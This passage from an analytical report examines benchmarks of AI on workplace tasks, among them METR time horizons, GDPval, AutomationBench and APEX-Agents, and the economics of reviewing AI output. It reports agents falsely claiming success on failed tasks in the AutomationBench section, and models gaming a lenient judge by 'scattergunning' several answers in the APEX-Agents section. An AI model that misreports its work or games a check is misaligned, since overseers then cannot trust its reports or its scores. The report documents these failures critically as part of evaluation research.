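Progress then sped up. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours.

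She did not take that figure literally, because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at most of the tasks, and few of the rest were long enough to show where it would fail. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

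METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, Astra had reached the top of Cotra's range by November.

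The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the horizon of a working week is much less certain than the 2025 figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is more certain than the length of the horizons.

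The same proportional increase in the horizon can, however, represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. In this fit, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

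### Work without an automatic check

METR chose its original tasks to be self-contained, with clear goals that software can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found that time horizons grew similarly in these fields but differed in length, and it expects them to differ by factors of hundreds or more across all economically valuable tasks.

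METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved somewhat at designing tests, however. Faisal reported that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. METR had too few tasks of this kind to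 calculate a trend.

A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive, works best where software can check the answer. This is possible in programming and mathematics, but software can't check whether a marketing plan is good.

Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its own researchers use AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. The 46 percent success rate implies a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most, far less than a working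 week.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80 percent horizons for real work. Faisal reported these estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Those ratios are less certain than the gap itself. Naam estimated the models' time horizons from their scores on a general index of AI ability instead of using METR's own measurements. He also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody could do a tenth of the tasks that employees assign, for example because a file is missing, even a perfect agent would succeed only 90 percent of the time. That would shorten the 80 percent horizon a lot. METR's tasks should include far fewer impossible ones because METR checks them before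 use.

### What a stricter standard does to the horizon

A model can be useful for paid work even at its 50 percent horizon, where half of all attempts fail. At the pump firm, a quote takes 40 minutes by hand and averaged about 15 minutes with AI when 6 percent of quotes were faulty. If half are faulty, the average rises to 28 minutes, so AI still saves time. If checking also takes 35 minutes instead of 10, the average rises to 53 minutes, and the account manager would be better off without AI.

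Where checking is slow or impossible, the firm needs a much higher success rate. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for converting one standard into another. Suppose AI has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If half of attempts succeed on tasks of length *H*, a quarter succeed on tasks of 2*H*, and an eighth on tasks of 3*H*:

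P(success) = 0.5^(T / H)

Solving for *T* gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

T = H × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80 percent horizon would be 0.32 × *H*, or about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon would be 0.0145 × *H*, or about one seventieth. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80 percent horizon of about 13 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 35 minutes.

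GPT-5's two horizons allow a test of this assumption. The table's middle column applies Ord's model to the 50 percent horizon. The last column uses a logistic curve through both horizons METR reported.

| Success rate | Constant chance of failure | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

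GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 5.5 times its 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Ord's model, which assumes a constant chance of failure per minute of task length, predicts a ratio of 3.1, so GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than the model implies. This comparison isn't decisive, because Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length in the range that includes 25 minutes. In that range, a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

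Repeated attempts at the same tasks are stronger evidence against the assumption. METR had GPT-5 attempt each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on every attempt, all six attempts would end the same way for only about 3 percent of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). Tasks of similar length therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, and Ord's model leaves this out.

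The model is still a useful warning of how quickly a horizon shrinks under a stricter standard. GPT-5's horizon fell even more between 50 and 80 percent reliability than the model predicts. At 99 percent, the two curves in the table differ by a factor of four, and no measurements show which is closer. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Nobody has therefore measured the horizon at the level of reliability a business would need to stop checking the AI's work.

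### MIT's ratings by workers

Mertens and colleagues covered a much wider range of work than METR. They began with O*NET's task list and used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could reduce the time required by at least 10 percent. About 63 percent of the tasks qualified. GPT-5 then turned these into short work scenarios that contained all the necessary information.

The researchers gave the scenarios to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated how a manager would view each answer, from 1 to 9. The workers did not know that AI had written the answers. The researchers have so far collected more than 60,000 ratings, covering 6,648 tasks.

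| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Usable without edits, meets the minimum | 60% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27% |

Ratings of 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful but needed editing, which counts as augmentation. Lower ratings meant someone would have to redo much or all of the work.

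Success rates differed less between occupations than one might expect. About 50 percent of answers to legal tasks were usable without edits, compared with 56 percent in business and finance, 56 percent in computing and mathematics, and 64 percent in office administration. Installation and repair scored highest, at 69 percent, but only because the study left out physical tasks.

Task length made little difference. Across all models, the fitted curve was:

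P(usable without edits) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T))

With *T* in minutes, the MIT curve gives success rates of 68 percent for a 10-minute task, 62 percent for a 100-minute task and 55 percent for a 1,000-minute task (about two working days). This decline is much slower than a constant chance of failure per minute would produce. If AI succeeds on 60 percent of tasks of one length, Ord's model, which assumes such a constant chance, predicts success on 0.6 percent of tasks ten times as long (0.6¹⁰), while the MIT curve predicts about 53 percent.

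Newer models did better at tasks of every length. For tasks that take about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues call this broad improvement a "rising tide", as opposed to a "crashing wave", in which AI goes from nearly always failing at a type of task to nearly always succeeding within a short time. Larger models improved on smaller ones mainly at short tasks.

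The time horizon is a poor summary of a curve this flat. With a slope of 0.27, the 50 percent horizon is more than 100,000 times as long as the 80 percent horizon. A small rise in success rates also lengthens the horizon greatly. In the MIT data, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's, although success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The MIT researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

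Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the same pace, by 2030 AI will complete most of the tasks in their study without edits 88 to 97 percent of the time. For work at least as good as an average worker's, the range is 85 to 96 percent. They expect near-perfect success at that level only around 2035.

These dates are later than Suleyman's forecast for most digital tasks, "certainly by '28". But his forecast concerned human-level performance, and AI could match people on most tasks well before it is right nearly every time. The researchers describe their projection as an upper bound, because computing power may not keep growing so fast. The projection is also based on only about a year of progress among the best models, none released after August 2025, so it excludes the latest generation.

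Even if 88 to 97 percent of answers are good enough, someone would have to find the other 3 to 12 in every 100. How much time people save would depend on how long that takes, which the study did not measure.

### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues applied their method to METR's data and found a slope of 1.08, four times as steep as their own. If the success rate is 60 percent at one task length, then for tasks ten times as long it falls to 53 percent on the MIT curve and 34 percent on METR's. On the curve implied by GPT-5's two horizons, which is steeper still, it falls to about 19 percent.

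The researchers tested several explanations:

- METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, which AI almost always gets right. Without the shortest tasks, the slope was still 0.99.
- Workers in the MIT study may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve. To explain the whole difference, they would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5.
- Combining many models could hide steeper curves for individual ones, but most models' own curves were about as flat as the combined one.

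They think it more likely that the kind of task matters. In a program, one mistake can make everything after it fail, so a longer task has more chances to fail completely. A memo with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable.

The study's design probably also made its long tasks easier. A market analysis may take a week because someone has to find the figures, ask colleagues about them and resolve contradictions. A scenario that supplies all the facts in about 150 words removes much of that work. The models also didn't have to open files or use other programs.

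The ratings have weaknesses too. One worker judged each answer, and people who do the same job may disagree about what is acceptable. Random disagreement between raters would make success appear to depend less on task length than it does. A worker reading an answer can also miss errors that a test would catch, such as a price quote based on last year's prices.

The 60 percent covers only tasks that GPT-4 had already picked as suitable for a language model, so it isn't a share of all work. The study is strong evidence that AI can produce acceptable short documents in a wide range of occupations, but much weaker evidence about projects that take a week. METR's tasks are closer to real projects of that length, but they cover a far narrower range of work.

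### Average success and consistency

Both groups report average success rates, and the same average can come from very different patterns of failure. An AI with an independent 90 percent chance of getting a task right on each attempt will get it right eight times in a row only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸), so someone has to check all of its work. A 90 percent average could also come from an AI that always gets nine of its ten tasks right and always fails the tenth. An employer who knew which task it failed could give that task to a person and stop checking the others.

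Repeating each task distinguishes the two patterns. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, define three measures for this, shown here for an AI with an independent 60 percent chance on every attempt:

| Measure | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | A single attempt succeeds | 60% |
| Pass@3 | At least one of three attempts succeeds | 94% |
| Pass³ | All three attempts succeed | 22% |

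Pass@3 suits work where someone can easily pick out the good attempt, such as writing a program that has reliable tests. Pass³ comes closer to measuring what an employer needs from an AI working unsupervised. A developer advertising a model has a reason to prefer Pass@3, because its scores are usually higher.

ShellBench consists of 100 everyday tasks for a personal assistant, set in folders of messy and sometimes contradictory files. An agent passes a task only if it satisfies every requirement. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed an average of 62.5 percent of single attempts across five scaffolds.

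One task asks the agent to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that support the choice. Of 846 attempts across all the models, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they did not name the required files. The pass rate was therefore 26 percent with the file requirement and would have been 87 percent without it. Hua and colleagues' standard includes the requirement, but most people choosing a place for dinner would probably accept the answer without the files.

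### AutomationBench and false reports of success

Zapier, which sells software that connects other companies' applications, developed AutomationBench to test AI agents on business tasks. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that each task gives an agent a small simulated company with customer records, emails and spreadsheets. The agent works alone and can't ask questions. When it stops, a program checks the company's data and ignores what the agent wrote about its work.

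In one task, a salesperson asks the agent to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The agent has to choose among three customers with similar names, use the newer of two exchange rates, and find the notification rules in an old email. It also has to notice that the customer's parent company has an urgent complaint open, and so notify another team. The program makes six checks, three of which confirm that the agent did not email the wrong teams, and the agent fails the task if it fails any of them.

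The best scores in each area of business, as of early December 2026, were:

| Area | Best model | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59% |
| Customer support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43% |

Scores are much higher on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, a version of the test that gives partial credit. The best models completed 94 percent of the separate objectives, and the top score was 79.3 percent after deductions for breaking rules, such as emailing the wrong people. If a task has six checks and an agent has an independent 94 percent chance of passing each one, it completes the whole task only 69 percent of the time (0.94⁶). Partial credit shows how close AI is to finishing the work, but the strict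 score is a better guide to whether a company could let AI do the work unsupervised.

AutomationBench has no human comparison, so a low score doesn't show that AI is worse than employees. Some employees would surely also miss the newer exchange rate or the parent company's complaint.

The agents' reports about their own work are a greater problem for supervision. In an analysis of earlier models, Zapier found that the agent had reported finishing the task in 72 percent of failures by Claude Opus, 84 percent by GPT-5.4 and 91 percent by Gemini. Some agents processed only part of a list and then wrote a summary as if they had processed all of it.

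Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right and wrongly reports success on 80 percent of its failures. It will report 92 tasks as done, and 32 of those, more than a third, will be wrong. A manager who checked only the eight tasks reported as unfinished would miss all 32.

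## GDPval: blind comparison with professionals' work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, compares AI's work directly with a professional's, while AutomationBench only checks whether an agent got every detail right. An AI and a professional do the same task, and other professionals choose between the results without knowing which one the AI produced. The AI has to produce finished files such as spreadsheets, slide decks and drawings, whereas the MIT study asked for answers of no more than 700 words.

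### How OpenAI built the test

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), among them health care, finance, manufacturing and government. Within each sector, the researchers chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They had the model GPT-4o classify every O*NET task of an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of the total, with more weight on important and frequent tasks.

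The researchers then recruited people from these occupations, accepting fewer than one in ten applicants. Those accepted had 14 years' experience on average, and each wrote tasks based on their past work. A task consists of a brief, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average, checking, among other things, that a colleague could complete it with the information provided.

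The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the paper's results come from these. The professionals estimated that a task takes about seven hours on average. A few very long tasks raise that average, and half of the published tasks take five hours or less.

### One task, from brief to verdict

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* prints the full brief for one public task, taken from the work of audio and video technicians. A touring band needs a stage plot, a one-page diagram that tells each venue's crew where to put the equipment. The band has two singers, a drummer, a guitarist and a bass player who also plays the accordion. The brief explains who needs a microphone or a loudspeaker facing them, what each musician wants to hear from their loudspeaker, and which instruments need a connection box. It asks for a PDF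 with icons, labels and numbered lists of all inputs and outputs.

The brief is detailed, but following it still requires some knowledge of the trade. The front of the stage must be at the bottom of the page, and the loudspeakers must be numbered counterclockwise from "stage right". Stage right is the performers' right, so it belongs on the left of the page. The numbers should run along the front from the bass player to the guitarist and end with the drummer at the back. If an AI took stage right to mean the right of the page, the crew would set up the band in mirror image.

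Experts in the occupation then receive the brief and the unlabelled deliverables, rank them and explain their choice. Each comparison takes more than an hour. In the original study, each model attempted each task three times and three experts judged each attempt, which gave nine verdicts per task. Suppose the AI's stage plots win three of the nine comparisons, tie one and lose five because the accordion's connection box is missing. The win-or-tie rate for that task would be four in nine, or 44 percent. A model's overall rate combines about 2,000 verdicts.

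The experts followed no marking scheme, so they could weigh correctness against layout and style as they saw fit. Two experts who judged the same deliverable agreed only 71 percent of the time. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, though an average over 2,000 is much stronger. The judging was also not perfectly blind, because some models had writing habits that could identify them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

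### The win-or-tie rate since 2025

In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did slightly worse than the professionals. Scores then rose quickly, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Result published | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12.5% |
| o3 | September 2025 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 39.0% |
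| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

An AI exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 percent, because ties count in its favour. If *t* is the share of comparisons that end in a tie, and the two sides win equally often, each side's rate is:

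win-or-tie rate at parity = (1 + t) / 2

The scores count ties as well as wins, so a model that wins as often as it loses scores 60 percent if a fifth of comparisons are ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6 percent, which means it lost more often than it won, however many ties there were. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent, so the judges preferred its work to the professionals' more often than the reverse, unless about 70 percent or more of its comparisons were ties.

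OpenAI said "expert human judges" scored GPT-5.2 and called the model its first to perform at or above the level of a human expert on these tasks. In the results table for GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses the same "wins or ties" label but does not identify the judges.

Some of the early differences between models came from presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude won 48 percent of comparisons for PowerPoint files but 14 percent for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22 percent. The occupations that produce plain text differ from those that produce slides, so formatting may not explain the whole gap between Claude's two results.

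GPT-5's score also rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, along with other instructions about checking and format. More than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares, and the new instructions eliminated them. This is a real improvement because clients care about formatting too, but formatting errors are easier to notice than a wrong number in a tidy spreadsheet.

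GPT-5.5's result is the latest in this series and predates all of today's leading models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, gave no win-or-tie rate for the model it describes, and OpenAI gave none for GPT-6 Astra in September.

### Scores from machine judges

Most newer results on GDPval tasks come from AI judges, which are much cheaper than paying experts for an hour per comparison. A judge built by OpenAI agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other (71 percent). However, it agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's better models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that AI models often favour their own answers.

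GDPval-AA is a machine-judged version run by Artificial Analysis. It uses OpenAI's public tasks but leaves out the professionals' deliverables, and instead compares AI models with one another. The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

According to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), a model rated 150 points above another wins about 70 percent of the time. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points. Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were within ten points of it, which is less than the margin of error.

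These ratings show which model is better, but not whether any model matches a professional. They also can't be compared across versions of the test. GPT-5.5 scored 1,769 on Artificial Analysis' original scale and 1,494 on the second version, although the model had not changed.

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI, publishes percentages that are average scores, not win-or-tie rates. According to its *Benchmarking methodology*, the scores are given by the model Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 213 of the public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 88.3 percent therefore does not show that it has overtaken GPT-5.5, whose 84.9 percent is a win-or-tie rate.

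Mercor also wrote 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval, and every model on its list scores lower on them than on GDPval. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88.3 percent on GDPval and 75.8 percent on the new tasks, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 85.9 and 76.4 percent. In an earlier list from Mercor, Grok 4.6 scored 86.0 and 61.8 percent.

The new tasks may be harder. Developers may also have trained their models on the public tasks or on close imitations of them. Among models with nearly the same score on the public tasks, scores on the new tasks are lower by anywhere from about 10 to 24 points, so greater difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. Such training could also affect the win-or-tie rates since September 2025, because the briefs have been public since then.

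### What review does to the savings

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that AI could do GDPval's tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but noted that this counted only the model's running time and the price of using it. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the speed and cost when a professional has to review the result.

In their simplest scenario, the professional has the AI do the task once and reviews its work. If the work isn't good enough, she throws it away and does the task herself:

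expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *w* the AI's success rate and *H* the time the task takes by hand. The researchers used the win-or-tie rate for *w*. This is the same calculation as the pump firm's in the first section, except that it leaves out the time spent instructing the AI.

AI saves time if the total is less than *H*:

M + R + (1 − w) × H < H

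M + R < w × H

w > (M + R) / H

Using the model therefore saves time only if its success rate is higher than the model's time plus the review time, divided by the time the task takes by hand. On average, the public tasks took 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, so it needed about 4.5 minutes. The break-even success rate is 113.5 / 404, or 28 percent.

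GPT-5's actual rate was 39 percent, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. That is 11 percent less than the professional's 404 minutes, so the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast, even though the model works 90 times as fast as a person. The saving in money is slightly larger, at 15 percent. Reviewing costs $86 on average and doing the task by hand costs $361, so the expected cost with GPT-5 is about $307.

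The table applies the same formula to other models. The last row assumes that review still takes 109 minutes. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as professionals, so it took up to 37 minutes per task.

| Model | Success rate | Expected time per task | Compared with 404 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 15% longer |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 2% shorter |
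| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 8% shorter |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 11% shorter |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 263 minutes | 35% shorter |

GPT-5.2's longer running time raises the break-even rate to 36 percent, but the professional can do other work while she waits. She spends about 227 minutes of her own time, 44 percent less than if she did the task by hand.

As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Even if a model worked instantly and never failed, checking its output would take 109 minutes per task, so work could go at most 3.7 times as fast. To go faster than that, people would have to review more quickly or stop reviewing some of the work.

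The researchers also considered a professional who keeps asking the AI to try again until the result is good enough. The expected time is then (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. METR's repeated runs suggest otherwise, since there were some tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. But a professional who explains what was wrong should get a better second attempt.

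Some of the formula's other assumptions understate the time saved. It treats every failed deliverable as worthless, though the professional could often repair it, and it ignores the fact that a firm would review a colleague's work anyway. Other assumptions overstate the time saved. The formula assumes that the reviewer never approves bad work, and it leaves out the time needed to write the brief. If writing a brief as thorough as the one for the stage plot took an hour, GPT-5's break-even rate would rise from 28 to 43 percent, and at 39 percent, using it would waste time.

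### What goes wrong, and how badly

According to the experts' written explanations, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Gemini and Grok frequently left out a promised file or ignored the reference data. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

To find out how serious the failures were, Patwardhan and colleagues took deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's and had other experts rate them:

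- In about 3 percent of cases, using the work would have been catastrophic. The definition includes insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.
- About 26 percent were bad and unfit for use, but not dangerous.
- Roughly half were acceptable, though the professional's version was better.
- In 23 percent of cases, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's version.

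GPT-5 lost 61 percent of its comparisons, and 29 percent of those losses were bad or catastrophic, so about 18 percent of all its deliverables were unfit for use. By this measure, a firm that only needs acceptable work could have used far more than the 39 percent of deliverables that won or tied.

The catastrophic failures made up only about 1.8 percent of all GPT-5's deliverables (0.61 × 0.03), or one in 55, but they could cancel the savings from using it. With review, GPT-5 saved about $54 per task. If the reviewers missed every catastrophic failure, the savings would disappear if the average failure cost more than about $3,000 ($54 / 0.018). If they caught nine in ten, the break-even cost would be about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis or a fraudulent recommendation can easily cost more than either amount. The researchers left these costs out of their calculation and acknowledged that such costs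 can be disproportionately high in some fields.

GDPval does not include a comparable figure for how often the professionals made catastrophic mistakes. Newer models presumably fail less often, but their win-or-tie rate could rise because mediocre failures became rarer, without the worst ones becoming rarer too.

### From "as good as an expert" to "automated"

GDPval is strong evidence about the quality of finished work, and it covers far more of the economy than most tests. It is weaker evidence of automation, mainly because the person who wrote the brief has already done part of the job. For a band's stage plot, for example, someone had to find out what the band needed, choose the relevant facts and decide what the plot should look like. Experts rated 89 percent of the public briefs as well specified.

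The researchers tested how much this help matters by cutting the briefs to 42 percent of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find the data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with them and had difficulty inferring the missing context. Later models may do better with short briefs, but their published win-or-tie rates come from tests with well-specified tasks.

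The AI also can't ask questions or get comments on a first draft. This can make the test harder than real work, where a technician unsure about the accordion would call the band. The test also leaves out a large part of many jobs, such as persuading a client to change a bad plan or noticing that two departments want different things.

Counting a tie as a success is reasonable if the question is whether AI matches a professional. But strictly speaking, automating work means meeting the standard it requires, and the professional's deliverable may not have met that standard. The AI could then tie or win with work that isn't good enough to use. It can also lose with acceptable work, as GPT-5 did in about half of its losses.

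An average also doesn't show which of GPT-5.5's deliverables are worse than a professional's, so someone still has to spend the 109 minutes per task reviewing them all.

Finally, GDPval tests a selective sample of work. Its 44 occupations come from a list of 831, and an occupation could qualify with up to 40 percent of its tasks non-digital. The 220 public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that the paper counts, or 14 percent. OpenAI also excluded tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. The pump firm's quote would be left out, because it depends on the firm's stock system and a private discount agreement. A score of 84.9 percent therefore does not mean that AI can do 84.9 percent of these jobs, let alone of all knowledge work.

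OpenAI stated most of these limits itself. The paper calls GDPval "a limited, initial cut of knowledge work tasks" and describes the tasks as "precisely-specified and one-shot, not interactive". It notes that in real life, people often have to work out what the task is. OpenAI's announcements have usually included the words "well-specified", but these are easy to overlook beside a claim to outperform professionals in 44 occupations.

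### APEX-Agents: finding the context

As scores on GDPval rose, other groups built tests that leave more of the work to the AI. APEX-Agents, which Mercor released in January 2026, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, professionals spent five to ten days building each of 33 simulated projects with documents, messages and software. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by finding the right information in those files. An AI judge marks the result against a list of requirements written by experts, and the agent passes only if the result meets all of them.

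When the test came out, the best agent passed 24 percent of tasks. By July, some models were scoring points by giving several answers to questions that had only one. For example, a model would value a company using both the median and the mean. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. The judge only checked whether the right answer was there, so models lost no points for the extra ones.

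In September, Bennett and colleagues cut the test to 240 tasks, 80 in each field, and made sure the files contained enough information to determine one answer. The revised test's new judge gives no credit for a requirement if the agent offers several answers. By early December, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 84.2 percent. Bennett and colleagues note that scores went up overall when they revised the test, so some of the rise from 24 percent comes from the clearer tasks.

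They also measured consistency. In September the best model passed 68.6 percent of tasks on a single attempt, but no model passed more than 56.3 percent on all four attempts. Sometimes a model found the convention it needed in the project's messages on one run, then didn't look for it on the next. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched the messages in only about 15 percent of runs, although they were told that useful information could be there. GDPval could not have revealed this weakness, because its briefs supply the context.

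### Agents' Last Exam: specialist software and strict checks

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun and 309 co-authors, June 2026) covers a wider range of work, with tasks from 55 branches of non-physical work. The stated aim of the project, led by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, is to narrow the gap between success on benchmarks and effects on GDP. Agents have to use professional software, for example to lay out a circuit board, simulate how plastic fills a mould or build a 3D model. A shorter task is to calculate legal fees from a billing register under the rules of a particular jurisdiction.

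Programs compare the results with reference answers that the agent can't see, so no human or AI judge is involved. This avoids the bias of judges who favour good formatting, but a program can check only what its authors thought to test, as Hua and colleagues' audit of APEX-SWE showed.

The current version has 122 public tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra completes the most, 47.5 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9 percent, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. Scores are much higher with partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9 percent of tasks but earned 77.4 percent of the available credit.

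Companies do not always say which of the two figures they are reporting. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra listed a score of 59.3 percent on the first version of the test. That matches the model's partial-credit score on Snorkel AI's list. The same list shows that the model fully completed 34.2 percent of tasks.

The test is broad but not representative of office work. Of its 122 tasks, only 19 come from business and finance and two from law, compared with 42 from engineering and the physical and life sciences. The leaderboard has no score for human professionals, so readers can't tell whether a specialist would score higher than 47.5 percent under the same strict checks. One of the test's creators said in a talk published by Snorkel AI that it should have been called "Agent's First Exam", because it is a first attempt to test the workflows of real experts and certainly not the last. Like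 GDPval and APEX-Agents, the test doesn't measure whether a client would accept and pay for the work, which is the standard the Remote Labor Index uses.

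## Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's office tasks: would the work be accepted?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects well enough that a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects that took the original freelancers 28.9 hours on average, about four times as long as the average GDPval task. A few very long projects raise that average, and half took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633 and the median $200.

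### Choosing and judging the projects

The researchers found most of the projects through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. They hired 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for $41 each on average. Each sample consisted of the brief, the files needed to do the job and the finished work. The researchers started with 550 projects and kept 240 after checking that each contained everything needed to complete it.

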